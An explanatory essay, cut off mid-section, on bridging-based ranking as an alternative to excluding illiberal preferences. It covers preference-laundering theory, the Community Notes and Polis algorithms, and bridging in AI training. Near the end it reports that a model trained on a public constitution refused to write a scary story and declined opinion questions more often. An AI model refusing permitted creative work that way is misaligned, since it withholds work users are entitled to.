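# Bridging-based ranking as an alternative to classifying preferences as illiberal

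## What does it mean to screen out illiberal preferences, and why seek an alternative?

Bridging-based ranking orders items, such as social media posts, policy proposals or rules for an AI system, by how much people who usually disagree with each other all approve of them. Its early advocates wanted to make online platforms less divisive, but it may also offer a way around an older problem in moral and political philosophy. When many people's preferences are combined into one result, some are likely to be illiberal, meaning preferences for denying other people equal rights, liberties or standing. One remedy is to classify preferences as illiberal by their content, then exclude them or give them less weight. Bridging instead promotes what opposing groups both like, without labelling any preferences, in the hope that demands to treat some people worse will seldom have support from both.

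Suppose a company asks 1,000 people to vote on rules for its chatbot. Most of the proposals cover routine matters such as answer length or slang, but one would have the chatbot refuse to help members of a small religious minority apply for permission to open a place of worship, while still helping everyone else with the same paperwork. This rule passes by simple majority, with 600 votes in favor and 400 against. The 400 include all 50 voters who belong to the minority.

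### Adding preferences up

Preference aggregation means combining many people's preferences or ratings into one ranking, rule or training signal (the feedback from which an AI system learns how to answer). A majority vote is about the simplest kind, and its obvious flaw here is that it ignores how much each person cares. But weighting votes by strength of preference does not necessarily protect the minority. Suppose each of the 600 supporters favors the rule with a strength of 2, each of the 50 members of the minority opposes it with a strength of 10, and each of the other 350 opponents opposes it with a strength of 1. The supporters' total is 1,200 and the opponents' is 850, so the rule still passes.

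Sums like this have a serious theory behind them. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, derived one from three axioms. Each person's preferences must be consistent in the sense that decision theory requires, and so must the moral preferences of whoever is judging. The third axiom holds that if somebody prefers A to B and nobody prefers B to A, then A is morally better. Together they imply that the value of an outcome to society is

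W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

where Uᵢ measures how strongly person i wants that outcome and every weight aᵢ is greater than zero. A fourth axiom, which requires the formula to treat all individuals alike, makes the weights equal. Nothing in the formula depends on what a preference is *for*. A wish for dinner and a wish to see the neighbours humiliated enter on the same terms.

The legal scholar Howard Chang (2000) reviewed the problems this causes in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*. In one example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a majority is so prejudiced that it finds merely knowing a minority is present disagreeable. A utilitarian sum could favour removing the minority, especially a small one. R. M. Hare, defending utilitarianism, dismissed such cases as fantasy, arguing that no real bigots want their way intensely enough to outweigh their victims' suffering. Chang answered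 that their feelings need not be extraordinarily intense, because for any strength of feeling on the two sides, a large enough ratio of bigots to victims makes the sum favour the bigots. Chang also pointed to ordinary cases in which prejudice only has to tip a close decision. This seems right, and the chatbot vote is such a case.

### What Harsanyi, Dworkin and Goodin would leave out

Harsanyi excluded from the sum "all clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice", because his theory rests on goodwill towards others, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt someone else. A malicious person remains a member of the moral community, but their hostile preferences are not counted.

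The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin looked at the object of a preference instead of the motive. In *The DeFunis Case*, a 1976 essay for The New York Review of Books, he separated personal preferences, which concern a person's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from external preferences, which concern what other people should get. If healthy racists want scarce medicine to go to a white patient ahead of a black patient who needs it more, and officials count that wish, the black patient loses out because others think less of him. Dworkin concluded that a utilitarian who means to treat people as equals should count only personal preferences.

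Robert Goodin named the general practice in his 1986 essay *Laundering preferences*. The essay contrasts output filters, which forbid certain results however popular they are, with input filters, which exclude certain preferences from the calculation. A rights floor, a fixed list of protections that no aggregated result may override, is an output filter. Goodin thought it insufficient because a state that counts a degrading preference has already disrespected the people that preference degrades, even if a right then blocks the outcome.

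These filters would remove different ballots in the chatbot vote. Harsanyi's removes supporters who act from spite, but it may well keep a supporter who sincerely believes that the minority's worship endangers souls and bears its members no ill will. Dworkin's removes both kinds of supporter, because the rule doesn't change what the chatbot does for them. It also removes the 350 sympathetic opponents, whose preferences are also about how other people are treated. That leaves the 50 members of the minority, with a total of 500 against the rule and nothing for it.

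Goodin also tried to show that laundering can respect the people whose preferences it removes. Some people wish they did not have the desires they have, and others would stop meddling in their neighbours' lives if the neighbours stopped meddling in theirs. Goodin also argued that a sadist enjoys humiliating a person more than kicking a dog only because society recognizes a person's greater dignity, so the sadist's desires presuppose public respect for that dignity. The bargain over mutual tolerance is plausible, but the argument about the sadist, though ingenious, would probably not persuade a sadist. Goodin allowed that some exclusions might need a justification from outside people's own preferences.

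### Classification and its difficulties

All of these proposals require somebody to decide which preferences to exclude, and their proponents were fairly candid about how hard that is. Harsanyi noted that Leonard Nelson, an earlier writer, had offered no clear formal criterion for telling legitimate interests from illegitimate ones, and he left the problem for another occasion. Dworkin admitted that personal and external preferences are sometimes so entangled that no practical test could separate them. For example, a white student who wants white classmates has a preference about his own company, but it often grows out of contempt for black people. Chang added that Dworkin never specified what counts as a "good". If seeing one's political views prevail is a good, any external preference becomes a personal one.

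Scholars who accept the general idea disagree about which preferences to exclude. Chang cites C. Edwin Baker, who would exclude external preferences only when they deny people's inherent equality or worth. This test is narrower than Dworkin's and doesn't exclude ordinary altruism. But Larry Alexander observed that a person can think certain roles are morally wrong for women without thinking that women are worth less. Alexander called such a preference intrinsically immoral anyway, though Baker's test would seem to allow it.

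It can be hard to tell in practice whether a preference is illiberal. Imagine a proposed rule under which the chatbot advises schools to forbid teachers to wear visible religious dress. One voter approves because she thinks a state school should favour no religion, and she would apply the ban to crosses, turbans and headscarves alike. Another approves because he dislikes seeing headscarves. Their votes don't reveal this difference. Even if the first voter's reason were known, liberals would disagree about the rule. Some would call it illiberal because it may force people out of their jobs if their faith requires special clothing, while leaving people of other faiths unaffected. Others would call it a requirement of liberal neutrality.

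Limits on immigration raise a similar difficulty. Chang argues that xenophobic preferences should not count as a reason for such limits. But by Dworkin's test, a worker who fears for his wages or a tenant who worries about rent has a personal preference. Anyone who classifies the statement "admit fewer immigrants" by its content alone must either discard the worker's preference along with the xenophobe's or count both. Asking voters for their reasons helps only until they learn which reasons get a vote counted.

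People whose votes do not count will also want to know who decided this. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whom Chang cites, objected that ignoring external preferences is a kind of "undercounting" that denies equal concern to the people who hold them. Dworkin had described including these preferences as double counting. Chang thinks this begs the question, because it looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided that external preferences should not count. Dworkin's better argument is that a theory built on weighing everyone's preferences equally cannot be neutral towards the Nazi view that some people's preferences should weigh less. Chang doubts that counting the Nazi's preference is strictly a contradiction, but he agrees that utilitarians who count it end up serving a theory they consider false. This is probably reason enough for a liberal to exclude the preference,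 but it is a much weaker reason for a voter who never accepted that everyone's preferences should weigh equally.

In the chatbot case, the company would presumably decide which preferences count as illiberal, and its decisions could be influenced by its need to keep customers and placate governments, and by its staff's politics. A supporter of the rule on religious dress who loses a vote can try again, but one whose vote the company has discarded as illiberal has no such chance. The minority has some reason to worry too, because a company that can discard other people's preferences could later discard the minority's, such as a wish to reserve its schools for its own children. Goodin recognized a version of this problem and relied on elections as a check after the fact, at least where people eventually become grateful for the interference, though committed opponents of a religious minority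 seem unlikely to.

Automating the screening may make matters worse. *Bridging Algorithms as Practical Tools for Depolarisation*, an introduction for peacebuilders from the Catalan peace institute ICIP, discusses classifiers that score text for qualities such as compassion or respect. It calls them more of a "black box" than vote-based methods, because it isn't always clear why a text got its score, and less suitable where transparency and procedural fairness are critical. A classifier for illiberal preferences would have the same defect, with more at stake for the people it scores.

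### The bridging proposal

Bridging keeps every vote but combines the votes differently. For the rule against helping the minority, suppose that the voters' earlier answers sort them into two camps, whose members tend to vote like each other and unlike the other camp. The rule wins approval from 540 of the 600 people in the first camp but only 60 of the 400 in the second. Another proposal, that the chatbot should describe every religion's beliefs accurately and without mockery, wins 348 votes in the first camp and 232 in the second.

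| Proposed rule | First camp | Second camp | All voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to help the minority | 90% | 15% | 60% |
| Describe every religion accurately | 58% | 58% | 58% |

A plain count ranks the hostile rule first. Bridging-based ranking instead gives each item a bridging score. If that score were simply the lower of the two camps' approval rates, the hostile rule would rank second. Working systems use more elaborate formulas to similar effect. This method doesn't require anyone to call the hostile rule illiberal or ask its supporters for their reasons.

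Bridging-based ranking was in use before it had that name. Polis, an open-source tool for online consultation, groups participants by how they vote on each other's statements and can show which statements win support in every group. Its notable users include policymakers in Taiwan. In 2021 Twitter began testing Birdwatch, which let users attach explanatory notes to misleading posts and considered whether the people who rated a note helpful seemed to have different perspectives. Birdwatch later became Community Notes, and ICIP reports trials of the same feature on Meta's platforms, TikTok and YouTube.

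*Bridging-Based Ranking* (2022), a report by the technology researcher Aviv Ovadya for Harvard's Belfer Center, set out the general idea and cited both systems as forerunners. Ovadya criticized engagement-based ranking, the common practice of showing people whatever they seem most likely to click on, watch or answer. Ovadya argued that this practice rewards politicians and journalists who supply threats and quarrels, because people pay attention to them. A bridging system would instead reward content that leads to "positive interactions across diverse audiences", even on divisive topics.

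So bridging was not originally proposed as an answer to Harsanyi's problem. Ovadya stressed that it can work without analysing content, but for the practical reason that software often handles the local language badly where divisive ranking does the most harm. From the start, though, Ovadya also expected platforms to need far less moderation once hate stopped earning attention, and the Belfer Center presented bridging as a way to reduce polarization without more censorship. Using it to handle illiberal preferences extends that idea considerably.

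But Goodin's complaint about rights would also apply to bridging. A bridging score still counts the 600 hostile votes and only keeps them from winning, so anyone who thinks counting such votes is itself an insult will not find bridging an adequate substitute for laundering.

### What bridging has to show

Bridging also requires judgment, as classification does, because someone must choose whose votes to count and how to divide the voters into camps. Ovadya calls the neutrality of ranking systems "a mirage". If the company in the example had divided voters by age, and hostility to the minority had been equally common among young and old, the hostile rule would have won 60% in both camps and beaten the rule on accuracy. Even a sensible division leaves open whether agreement between camps makes a result fair, or whether the agreement has to come from what John Rawls called reasonable citizens,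 who already accept one another as free and equal.

When only one camp supports a demand for equality, bridging holds it back just as it would a demand for inequality. If the voters who reject the hostile rule are the same people who want a rule guaranteeing the minority equal help, that guarantee wins 10% of the first camp and 85% of the second, and it scores even worse than the hostile rule. Ovadya concedes that heavy-handed bridging might "hamper necessary activism and advocacy".

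Bridging may also fail altogether, most obviously when people are deeply polarized. If each camp rejects whatever the other likes, few proposals will score well, and those that do may be vague. ICIP observes that people agree much more easily on platitudes about a harmonious future than on the exact terms of a peace agreement. A company that asked two opposed camps about religion might get a rule that its chatbot should be "fair" to everyone, with no agreement on whether fairness includes helping the minority with its application.

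## How does an algorithm score agreement across a divide?

In the chatbot vote, the two camps were already defined. A real system usually has to find the divide from a table of ratings that is mostly blank, then use a formula to turn each side's approval into a score. Community Notes places every rater somewhere on a line. Polis sorts people into camps and multiplies the camps' approval rates, while Remesh, another consultation platform, takes the lowest rate. The choice of formula can change which proposal wins.

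### The Community Notes model

Volunteers on X, formerly Twitter, rate each Community Note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A note appears if enough of them "from different points of view" rate it helpful, according to X's help page. The program, first called Birdwatch, initially ignored points of view and recommended a note if 84% of the ratings were favourable, which left it open to manipulation by groups that coordinated their ratings. The platform switched to a bridging algorithm on 28 February 2022, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026).

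The new algorithm's designers, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described how it works. "Helpful" is worth 1 and "not helpful" 0, with "somewhat helpful" now worth 0.5. The algorithm predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ·fₙ

- μ is a baseline for how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- iᵤ is the rater's leniency. Someone who likes nearly everything gets a high value, so their approval of any one note is weaker evidence for it.
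- iₙ is the note intercept, the part of a note's support that the raters' leniency and viewpoints do not explain. It decides publication.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the polarity factors, which give the positions of the rater and the note on a line of disagreement. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side of zero, which raises the predicted rating, and negative when they are on opposite sides.

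The algorithm works from ratings alone, without information about how raters vote or what the notes are about. It starts with small random factors, then repeatedly predicts every recorded rating, measures the errors and adjusts all the values to reduce them. Raters who judged the same notes alike end up close together, because similar positions predict their similar ratings. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) fitted this kind of model to 212.9 million public ratings in about three hours on one graphics processor. They interpreted the main line of disagreement as left against right and found a second, apparently about trust in institutions, which a single factor cannot represent.

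Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that reversing the sign of every factor leaves all the predictions the same, so a positive value does not stand for any particular political side.

A popular note presents such a fit with two possible explanations. Perhaps the note is good, which means a high iₙ, or perhaps the people who rated it share its politics, which means a high fᵤ·fₙ. The designers tilted the fit towards politics. It minimises

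Σ(rating − prediction)² + 0.15 × (sum of squared intercepts) + 0.03 × (sum of squared polarity factors)

so a large intercept costs five times as much as an equally large factor. Wojcik and colleagues chose these penalties because they would rather miss some good notes than show bad ones, which might hurt the community and the company's reputation. To earn a high intercept, a note needs helpful ratings from people at different points on the line.

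In the 2022 version, X publishes a note if its intercept reaches 0.40. It labels a note "not helpful" if the intercept is −0.08 or below, and notes in between need more ratings.

### A worked example

Set μ at 0.2, which is realistic: *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) gives 0.17 as the value that the algorithm finds on X's full data. Suppose all raters are equally lenient, so that iᵤ = 0. Nine raters at f = +1 call a note helpful, and one at f = −1 calls it not helpful. The average rating is 0.9, enough to pass the old 84% rule. Ignoring the penalties for now, a perfect fit has to satisfy two equations:

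0.2 + iₙ + fₙ = 1 (the nine)

0.2 + iₙ − fₙ = 0 (the one)

The solution is iₙ = 0.3 and fₙ = 0.5. The intercept is below 0.40, so the note stays hidden. If the tenth rater also rates the note helpful, the right-hand side of the second equation becomes 1. The solution is then iₙ = 0.8 and fₙ = 0, and the note appears.

The nine raters together have no more influence on this result than the one dissenter. Ninety-nine against one would also give 0.3, because more approval from the same place on the line provides no information about the other end. Goyal and colleagues describe the note intercept as an average of what remains of each rating after subtracting the baseline, the rater's leniency and the effect of viewpoint. Here the remainder is 1 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.3 for each of the nine, and 0 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 for the dissenter.

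Adding the penalties barely changes these two results, but it does determine the result in a case where the equations have more than one solution. If all ten raters are at +1 and all call the note helpful, the equations require only that iₙ + fₙ = 0.8. The total penalty is smallest when the factor is five times the intercept. The table holds the raters' positions fixed, although the real system estimates them together with everything else.

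| Ten ratings | Average | iₙ without penalties | iₙ with penalties | fₙ with penalties | Reaches 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at +1 say helpful, one at −1 says not | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.51 | No |
| Nine at +1 and one at −1, all say helpful | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Ten at +1, all say helpful | 1.0 | Undetermined | 0.13 | 0.67 | No |
| Ten at 0, all say helpful | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.00 | Yes |

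With equal penalties, the one-sided note in the third row would have had an intercept of almost exactly 0.40. So the ratio between the two penalties strongly affects a note's intercept when only one side has rated it.

The last row shows a weakness in how the model treats new raters. The penalties also keep a rater's own factor near zero until the model has enough ratings to estimate it, so newcomers look neutral, and approval from neutral raters can only raise the intercept. Ten partisans with short records might therefore get a note published when ten known partisans could not. Goyal and colleagues propose estimating how well each rater's judgments reflect the quality of notes after accounting for viewpoint, and giving the better raters more influence. On 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, their version needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the standard model's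 accuracy on heavily rated notes. However, the test had no outside measure of a note's quality, and a rater who is right when most others are wrong would presumably lose influence too.

When many people at both +1 and −1 rate a note, the penalties hardly matter and the intercept is the plain average of the two sides' approval rates, minus μ. With μ at 0.2, a note that everyone on one side likes will reach 0.40 if 20% of the other side agree, because (1 + 0.2)/2 − 0.2 = 0.4. Real raters are spread all along the line, so this is only a rough guide, but the 0.40 threshold is a looser test than requiring both sides to approve.

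### What surrounds the formula

Andreou and Sirivianos, who worked from X's public code and rating data in June 2026, report that the live system uses the same formula and the same two penalties. It also adds models for topics and groups of raters, minimum margins of helpful ratings, and a requirement that the note's polarity factor lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The note with nine supporters and one opponent would fail this last check as well. Whether a note is published still appears to depend mostly on its intercept. In an earlier fit on a smaller dataset, they found that the intercept separated published notes from rejected ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.993 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, while the polarity factor scored only 0.44.

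Community Notes leaves out some raters, although bridging in principle counts everyone. A note needs at least five ratings, and a rater at least ten, before either enters the calculation. The 2022 version then fit its model twice. After the first run, it dropped raters whose early ratings matched fewer than 66% of the provisional verdicts, along with people who had written too many poorly received notes. These filters removed about half the raters and half the ratings before the final run.

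This exclusion differs from Harsanyi's and Dworkin's because it depends on a person's record rather than on what they want. But someone who regularly dissents from the cross-viewpoint verdict may lose their say in later verdicts.

The algorithm never learns anyone's politics, so the intercept might not measure appeal across political lines. Wojcik and colleagues tested this in April 2022 with a survey of 15,935 Twitter users who were not in the program. Among those who saw notes that the algorithm had scored highly, 64% found them helpful. Seeing a note made people about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. The researchers worked for Twitter and were assessing their own system, but they randomly assigned people to see a note or not, which makes the effect on beliefs fairly convincing. The evidence concerns factual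 corrections, though, and people may well divide differently over how to treat a minority.

### Multiplying approval rates or taking the lowest

On Polis and Remesh, people respond to statements instead of notes. *The Structure of Bridging*, by Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, compares the two platforms' scores and proposes replacements.

The Polis software finds camps by first filling in each missing vote with that statement's average. It then places everyone on a two-dimensional map using principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the directions in which data vary most. People who vote alike land near each other, and a clustering method divides the map into camps. The version that Blair and colleagues reproduced allows two to five camps. Each statement's score is the product of its approval rates in all the camps. The software adds one imaginary approval and one imaginary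 disapproval in each camp so that a couple of votes cannot produce a rate of 0% or 100%.

Remesh generally works with groups that the organisers name beforehand, such as Israelis and Palestinians in a peacebuilding exercise. It scores each statement by its approval rate in the group that approves of it least. Taiwan used Polis to inform its national rules on ridesharing, and the United Nations used Remesh in its peacebuilding work in Libya.

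The minimum and the product of the two camps' approval rates can rank statements differently. Blair and colleagues imagine a population in which one camp has 70% of the people and the other 30%, and a statement that 60% of everyone approves. If, out of 100 people, 42 supporters come from the large camp and 18 from the small one, the approval rate is 60% in both. The minimum is then 0.6, the highest it can be with 60% overall approval, and the product is 0.36. The product is highest, at about 0.43, when 30 supporters come from each camp, giving approval rates of 3/7 and 1. The minimum is then 3/7, also about 0.43.

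The product scores the second case higher because it effectively counts pairs of supporters from opposite camps. There are 42 × 18 = 756 such pairs in the first case and 30 × 30 = 900 in the second. Blair and colleagues call this idea of bridging "connectivity" and call the minimum's preference for equal rates "proportionality." Neither seems obviously right. Proportionality fits the view that both camps should be equally satisfied, while connectivity fits the view that a good statement links as many opponents as possible, even if most of the larger camp rejects it.

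Another difference matters more for illiberal preferences. The next table applies the formulas to the two chatbot rules, treating the camps as the two ends of the Community Notes line with μ = 0.2. It also includes a version of the hostile rule that the whole first camp and 35% of the second support.

| Proposed rule | First camp | Second camp | All voters | Note intercept | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
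| Refuse to help the minority | 90% | 15% | 60% | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Describe every religion accurately | 58% | 58% | 58% | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Refuse to help, with wider support | 100% | 35% | 74% | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

All three formulas rank the original hostile rule below the rule on accuracy. Once the hostile rule has wider support, the note intercept and the product both rank it first, although nearly two thirds of the second camp reject it. Its intercept also clears the 0.40 threshold, which the rule on accuracy narrowly misses. Only the minimum still ranks it below the rule on accuracy.

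Anyone who wants bridging to restrain illiberal majorities therefore has a reason to prefer the minimum, because enthusiasm in one camp cannot make up for rejection in the other. But the minimum ignores additional support in the more favorable camp, so a statement with 58% approval in both camps ties with one that has 58% in one and 100% in the other, although the second is more popular. A small camp can also block any proposal by refusing to approve it, including one to protect other people.

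### One partition or many

Polis and Remesh both divide people into a single set of groups before scoring statements, which is Blair and colleagues' main objection to them. People may disagree along several lines, and a statement that bridges one divide can split people along another. Suppose 100 people divide evenly by party and, independently, into town and country. Every country person and no townsperson approves of one statement, while half the people in each place and party approve of another. If the groups are based on party, both statements get 50% approval in each group and look equally bridging, although the first completely splits town from country.

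Their alternative lets the other statements supply the divisions. To score statement x, take some other statement y and split the participants into those who approve y and those who disapprove it. Work out how well x does on both sides of that split, using the minimum, the product or some similar formula. Then repeat this for every y and take the average:

B(x) = (1/m) Σ b(x, y)

where m is the number of statements and b(x, y) is x's score on the split that y creates. In the town and country case, suppose there is one statement that divides people by party and one that divides them by where they live. Using the minimum, the country people's statement scores 0.5 on the first split and 0 on the second, for an average of 0.25. The statement with half of everyone behind it scores 0.5 on both.

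Blair and colleagues prove that a bridging score has this form if and only if it obeys three axioms.

- Election additivity: if the same people vote on two separate lists of statements, x's score on the combined list is the average of its scores on the two lists, weighted by their lengths.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which person cast which set of votes.
- Homogeneity: replacing every voter with the same number of identical copies leaves the score unchanged.

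The proof first uses additivity to write the score as an average over single statements y. Anonymity then means that the score of x against y can depend only on how many people approve both, only x, only y, or neither. Homogeneity lets the proof replace these four counts with shares of the population, which contain the same information as the sizes of the groups that do and don't approve y, together with x's approval rate in each group.

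Anonymity and homogeneity are hard to object to, and most common voting rules satisfy them. Additivity is more demanding because it gives every statement equal weight, so what people happen to propose determines which divisions count. Suppose the chatbot ballot includes 30 other proposals. Twenty-nine concern slang and answer length and divide people in ways unrelated to religion, while one divides them exactly into the two original camps. On each of the 29 unrelated splits, the hostile rule has 60% support on both sides and the rule on accuracy has 58%. On the religious split, the hostile rule's minimum is 15% and the other rule's is still 58%. Averaged over all 30, the hostile rule wins by 0.585 to 0.58.

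If 15 of the 30 proposals had divided people by camp, the hostile rule would have scored 0.375 and lost easily. Participants could try to exploit this by submitting the same divisive statement in several wordings or by adding many trivial proposals to the ballot.

Blair and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs statements that meaningfully reflect how opinion divides. They expect contentious issues to attract more statements, and moderators to remove irrelevant ones. They also suggest having people or language models rate how substantial each statement is and giving platitudes less weight. That would probably help, but it would mean judging statements by their content, and bridging was attractive because it avoided this. The judgment would at least be milder, since calling a statement about slang unimportant is less insulting than calling a preference illiberal.

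### What changes in practice

The averaging still leaves open which formula to apply to each split. For proportionality, Blair and colleagues offer a family of averages that ranges from ordinary approval, where the split has no effect, to the minimum. For connectivity, they offer pairwise disagreement, which adjusts the product for the camps' sizes. With 30 supporters in each of two camps, the plain product is 0.43 if the camps have 70 and 30 members, but 0.36 if they have 50 each. Pairwise disagreement is 0.36 in both cases because it does not depend on how the opponents are distributed.

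A statement's pairwise disagreement score is, apart from a constant factor, a sum over every pair of people who approve it. Each pair adds the share of all statements on which the two vote differently. The score closely follows the idea that people who usually disagree should both approve, and it doesn't require sorting people into camps.

Blair and colleagues compared the methods using French presidential election surveys that let voters approve as many candidates as they liked. In the 2007 data, with 2,836 voters and 12 candidates, 47% approved of the centrist François Bayrou. Pairwise disagreement and the averaged minimum both ranked him first. Their reconstruction of the Polis method ranked him 11th and ranked Arlette Laguiller first, though her supporters were fewer and less varied. This is a poor result for a method meant to find common ground, and it was probably caused by where the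 clustering drew its boundaries. In the less one-sided 2002 data, the Polis method and the averaged minimum both ranked Jean-Pierre Chevènement first, with 30% approval, while pairwise disagreement ranked Lionel Jospin first, with 40% approval but more uniform supporters.

Missing votes can make rankings based on a single partition unreliable. People on Polis usually see only some of the statements, and in the public datasets the median conversation has 15.5% of the possible votes. Blair and colleagues randomly deleted votes from the French data and compared each method's new ranking with its ranking on the full data. The Polis method became noticeably less reliable when fewer than half the votes remained. When the deletions instead imitated how Polis selects statements to show people, its rankings at low voting rates were negatively correlated with the full ones, so statements that ranked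 high on the full data tended to rank low. The rankings from the two alternative methods remained stable. The real Polis system may do somewhat better than the reconstruction tested here, because it updates its groups as votes arrive, whereas the reconstruction clustered people only once, at the end.

In a real Polis conversation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage, with 339 participants and 54 statements, three scoring methods each ranked a different statement first. The top statement under the Polis method, with 59% approval, was a worry that customers would face higher prices and start spending less. Under the averaged minimum, it was a statement with 63% approval that no business should be able to pay less than a livable wage. Under pairwise disagreement, it was one with 72% approval that called the measure a good if imperfect start on income inequality. A city council looking for common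 ground would have found a reservation about the policy with the first method and support for it with either of the others.

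## How could cross-group agreement be used to train AI systems?

A bridging score rates an existing item, such as a note or a proposal. To influence what a model writes, an AI developer could use the score to choose the written principles that guide training, to reward the model's outputs during training, or to select among several drafts of an answer. Researchers have tried choosing principles and selecting drafts with real participants, but the best-developed plan for a bridging reward is still a proposal.

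### How ordinary training merges raters' views

In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which of two answers they prefer. The developer then fits a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical reward, so that the difference between two answers' rewards predicts how often people prefer one to the other. The language model learns to produce answers with high rewards. This method treats raters as interchangeable, so a disagreement about values looks the same as a careless mistake. If 60% of raters prefer that the chatbot refuse to help the religious minority and 40% prefer that it help, the standard formula gives refusal a reward 0.41 higher. Training can magnify the majority's lead. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that in the ideal case an answer's new probability is proportional to its old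 probability times e^(βr), where r is the reward and β is how strongly the developer pushes the model toward high rewards. A model that started out equally likely to help or refuse would refuse 60% of the time with β at 1, 88% with β at 5 and 98% with β at 10.

With more than two answers, the majority's favourite doesn't always win. Halpern and colleagues show that, given unlimited comparisons and no limits on the reward model, the rewards rank answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose the chatbot could refuse, help plainly, or help while praising the minority's faith. The 60% prefer these answers in that order, while the 40% like plain help best and refusal least. Plain help scores 0.7, refusal 0.6 and praise 0.2, so plain help wins as a compromise. But Halpern and colleagues say many developers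 first replace each split opinion with the majority's choice, treating the disagreement as noise. The reward then depends on how many head-to-head majority votes an answer wins, and refusal ranks first because it beats both other answers.

Neither version accounts for which raters usually disagree with each other. A bridging score needs that information, so the developer has to record who gave each rating.

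### Choosing principles

Constitutional AI, a training method from the AI company Anthropic, relies on a written list of principles, or constitution. A grader model compares two answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Its judgments shape the training reward. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this as more transparent than relying on crowdworkers' choices, because the public can read the principles and argue about them.

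In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, asked members of the American public to write a constitution for an AI system. Anthropic described the project in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), and Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) published the full study under the same name. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography, but the researchers could not use its tools to balance the sample by race. Participants also had to have recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because people in the pilots who had not done this submitted many confused or irrelevant statements. The requirement was reasonable, but it excluded people who pay little attention to AI and may still be affected by it.

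The participants voted on possible rules in a modified version of Polis and could add their own after casting 30 votes. The researchers supplied the first 21 rules and made some of them conflict on purpose. For example, one put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. In all, the process gathered 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes.

Only 275 statements remained after moderation. The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated them, using criteria set in advance. It removed hateful and offensive statements, as well as duplicates, nonsense, irrelevant remarks and demands that training could not meet. Many of the 852 removed statements were probably harmless. But moderators classified hateful proposals by content and removed them before the selection, so the process did not rely on cross-group agreement to reject them.

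One deleted statement would have restricted AI "from those with a criminal record". Anthropic lists it among the judgment calls and acknowledges that reasonable people could disagree. Some would call the preference illiberal, while others would call it an ordinary precaution.

The researchers chose among the remaining statements by Polis score, which is the product of the groups' approval rates. Polis had found two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. To keep the new constitution comparable to the one Anthropic's staff had written, the researchers worked down the ranking until they had the same number of distinct ideas, 95. This put the cutoff at 0.723, which was therefore not based on any theory of how much agreement is enough.

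The cutoff was still demanding. A statement could reach it with about 85% approval in both groups, or with approval from everyone in one group and 72% of the other. The hostile chatbot rule, with a product of 0.14, would have fallen far short, but the rule on describing every religion accurately would also have failed, with 0.34.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule, in which the principles that most participants choose govern everyone. This slightly understates what the score requires, since even a unanimous larger group could not pass a principle without strong support from the smaller one. The description is more accurate for minorities too small to form their own group. If a tenth of each group belonged to a religious minority, and all of them rejected a statement that everyone else approved, the statement would still score 0.81 and pass.

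After merging similar statements and rewording them as instructions, the researchers had 75 principles. About half the ideas overlapped with those of Anthropic's staff. The public's list emphasized objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for disabled people more, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. Several principles called for equal treatment, including one against discriminating by race or sexual preference. The final list did not include the researchers' own, more specific suggestions for achieving equality, which were that AI should prioritize marginalized communities and help rectify historical injustices. A statement that AI should not learn the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion failed because too few people agreed with it. The two rival statements about the common good and individual liberty failed because the groups disagreed.

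Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. They did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people who talked to them noticed little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. On a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information, the model with the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories. On opinion surveys, its answers were two or three percentage points less similar to those of every political group. Huang and colleagues think this was because it declined to answer more often.

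The two models also handled some sensitive questions differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it was real, while the other replied that it had no view. The public model also favoured a ban on dogfights to the death, while the other changed the subject. But the public model refused to write a scary story about death, apparently because the participants had approved the principle "Choose the response that is least scary". That principle may have been meant to prevent menacing chatbots rather than scary fiction. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people can agree on a general principle and disagree about how to apply it. They also wrote the test prompts to bring out differences, so these examples don't show how often the models answered differently.

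It is hard to know how much bridging contributed to these results, because the experiment compared the public's constitution with a company's rather than with one based on a plain vote count. A plain count would probably have produced much the same list, since most statements were not very divisive. For the median statement, the gap between the shares agreeing and disagreeing was about 75 percentage points.

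### Rewarding outputs

A developer who trains a model on agreed principles still has to hope that it applies them as the voters intended. Rewarding the outputs themselves would avoid this problem. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose doing so for AI models that write Community Notes. Some of these researchers work on Community Notes at X. They call the method reinforcement learning from community feedback. Their paper sets out a research plan and does not report training a model with it. The process would work roughly as follows:

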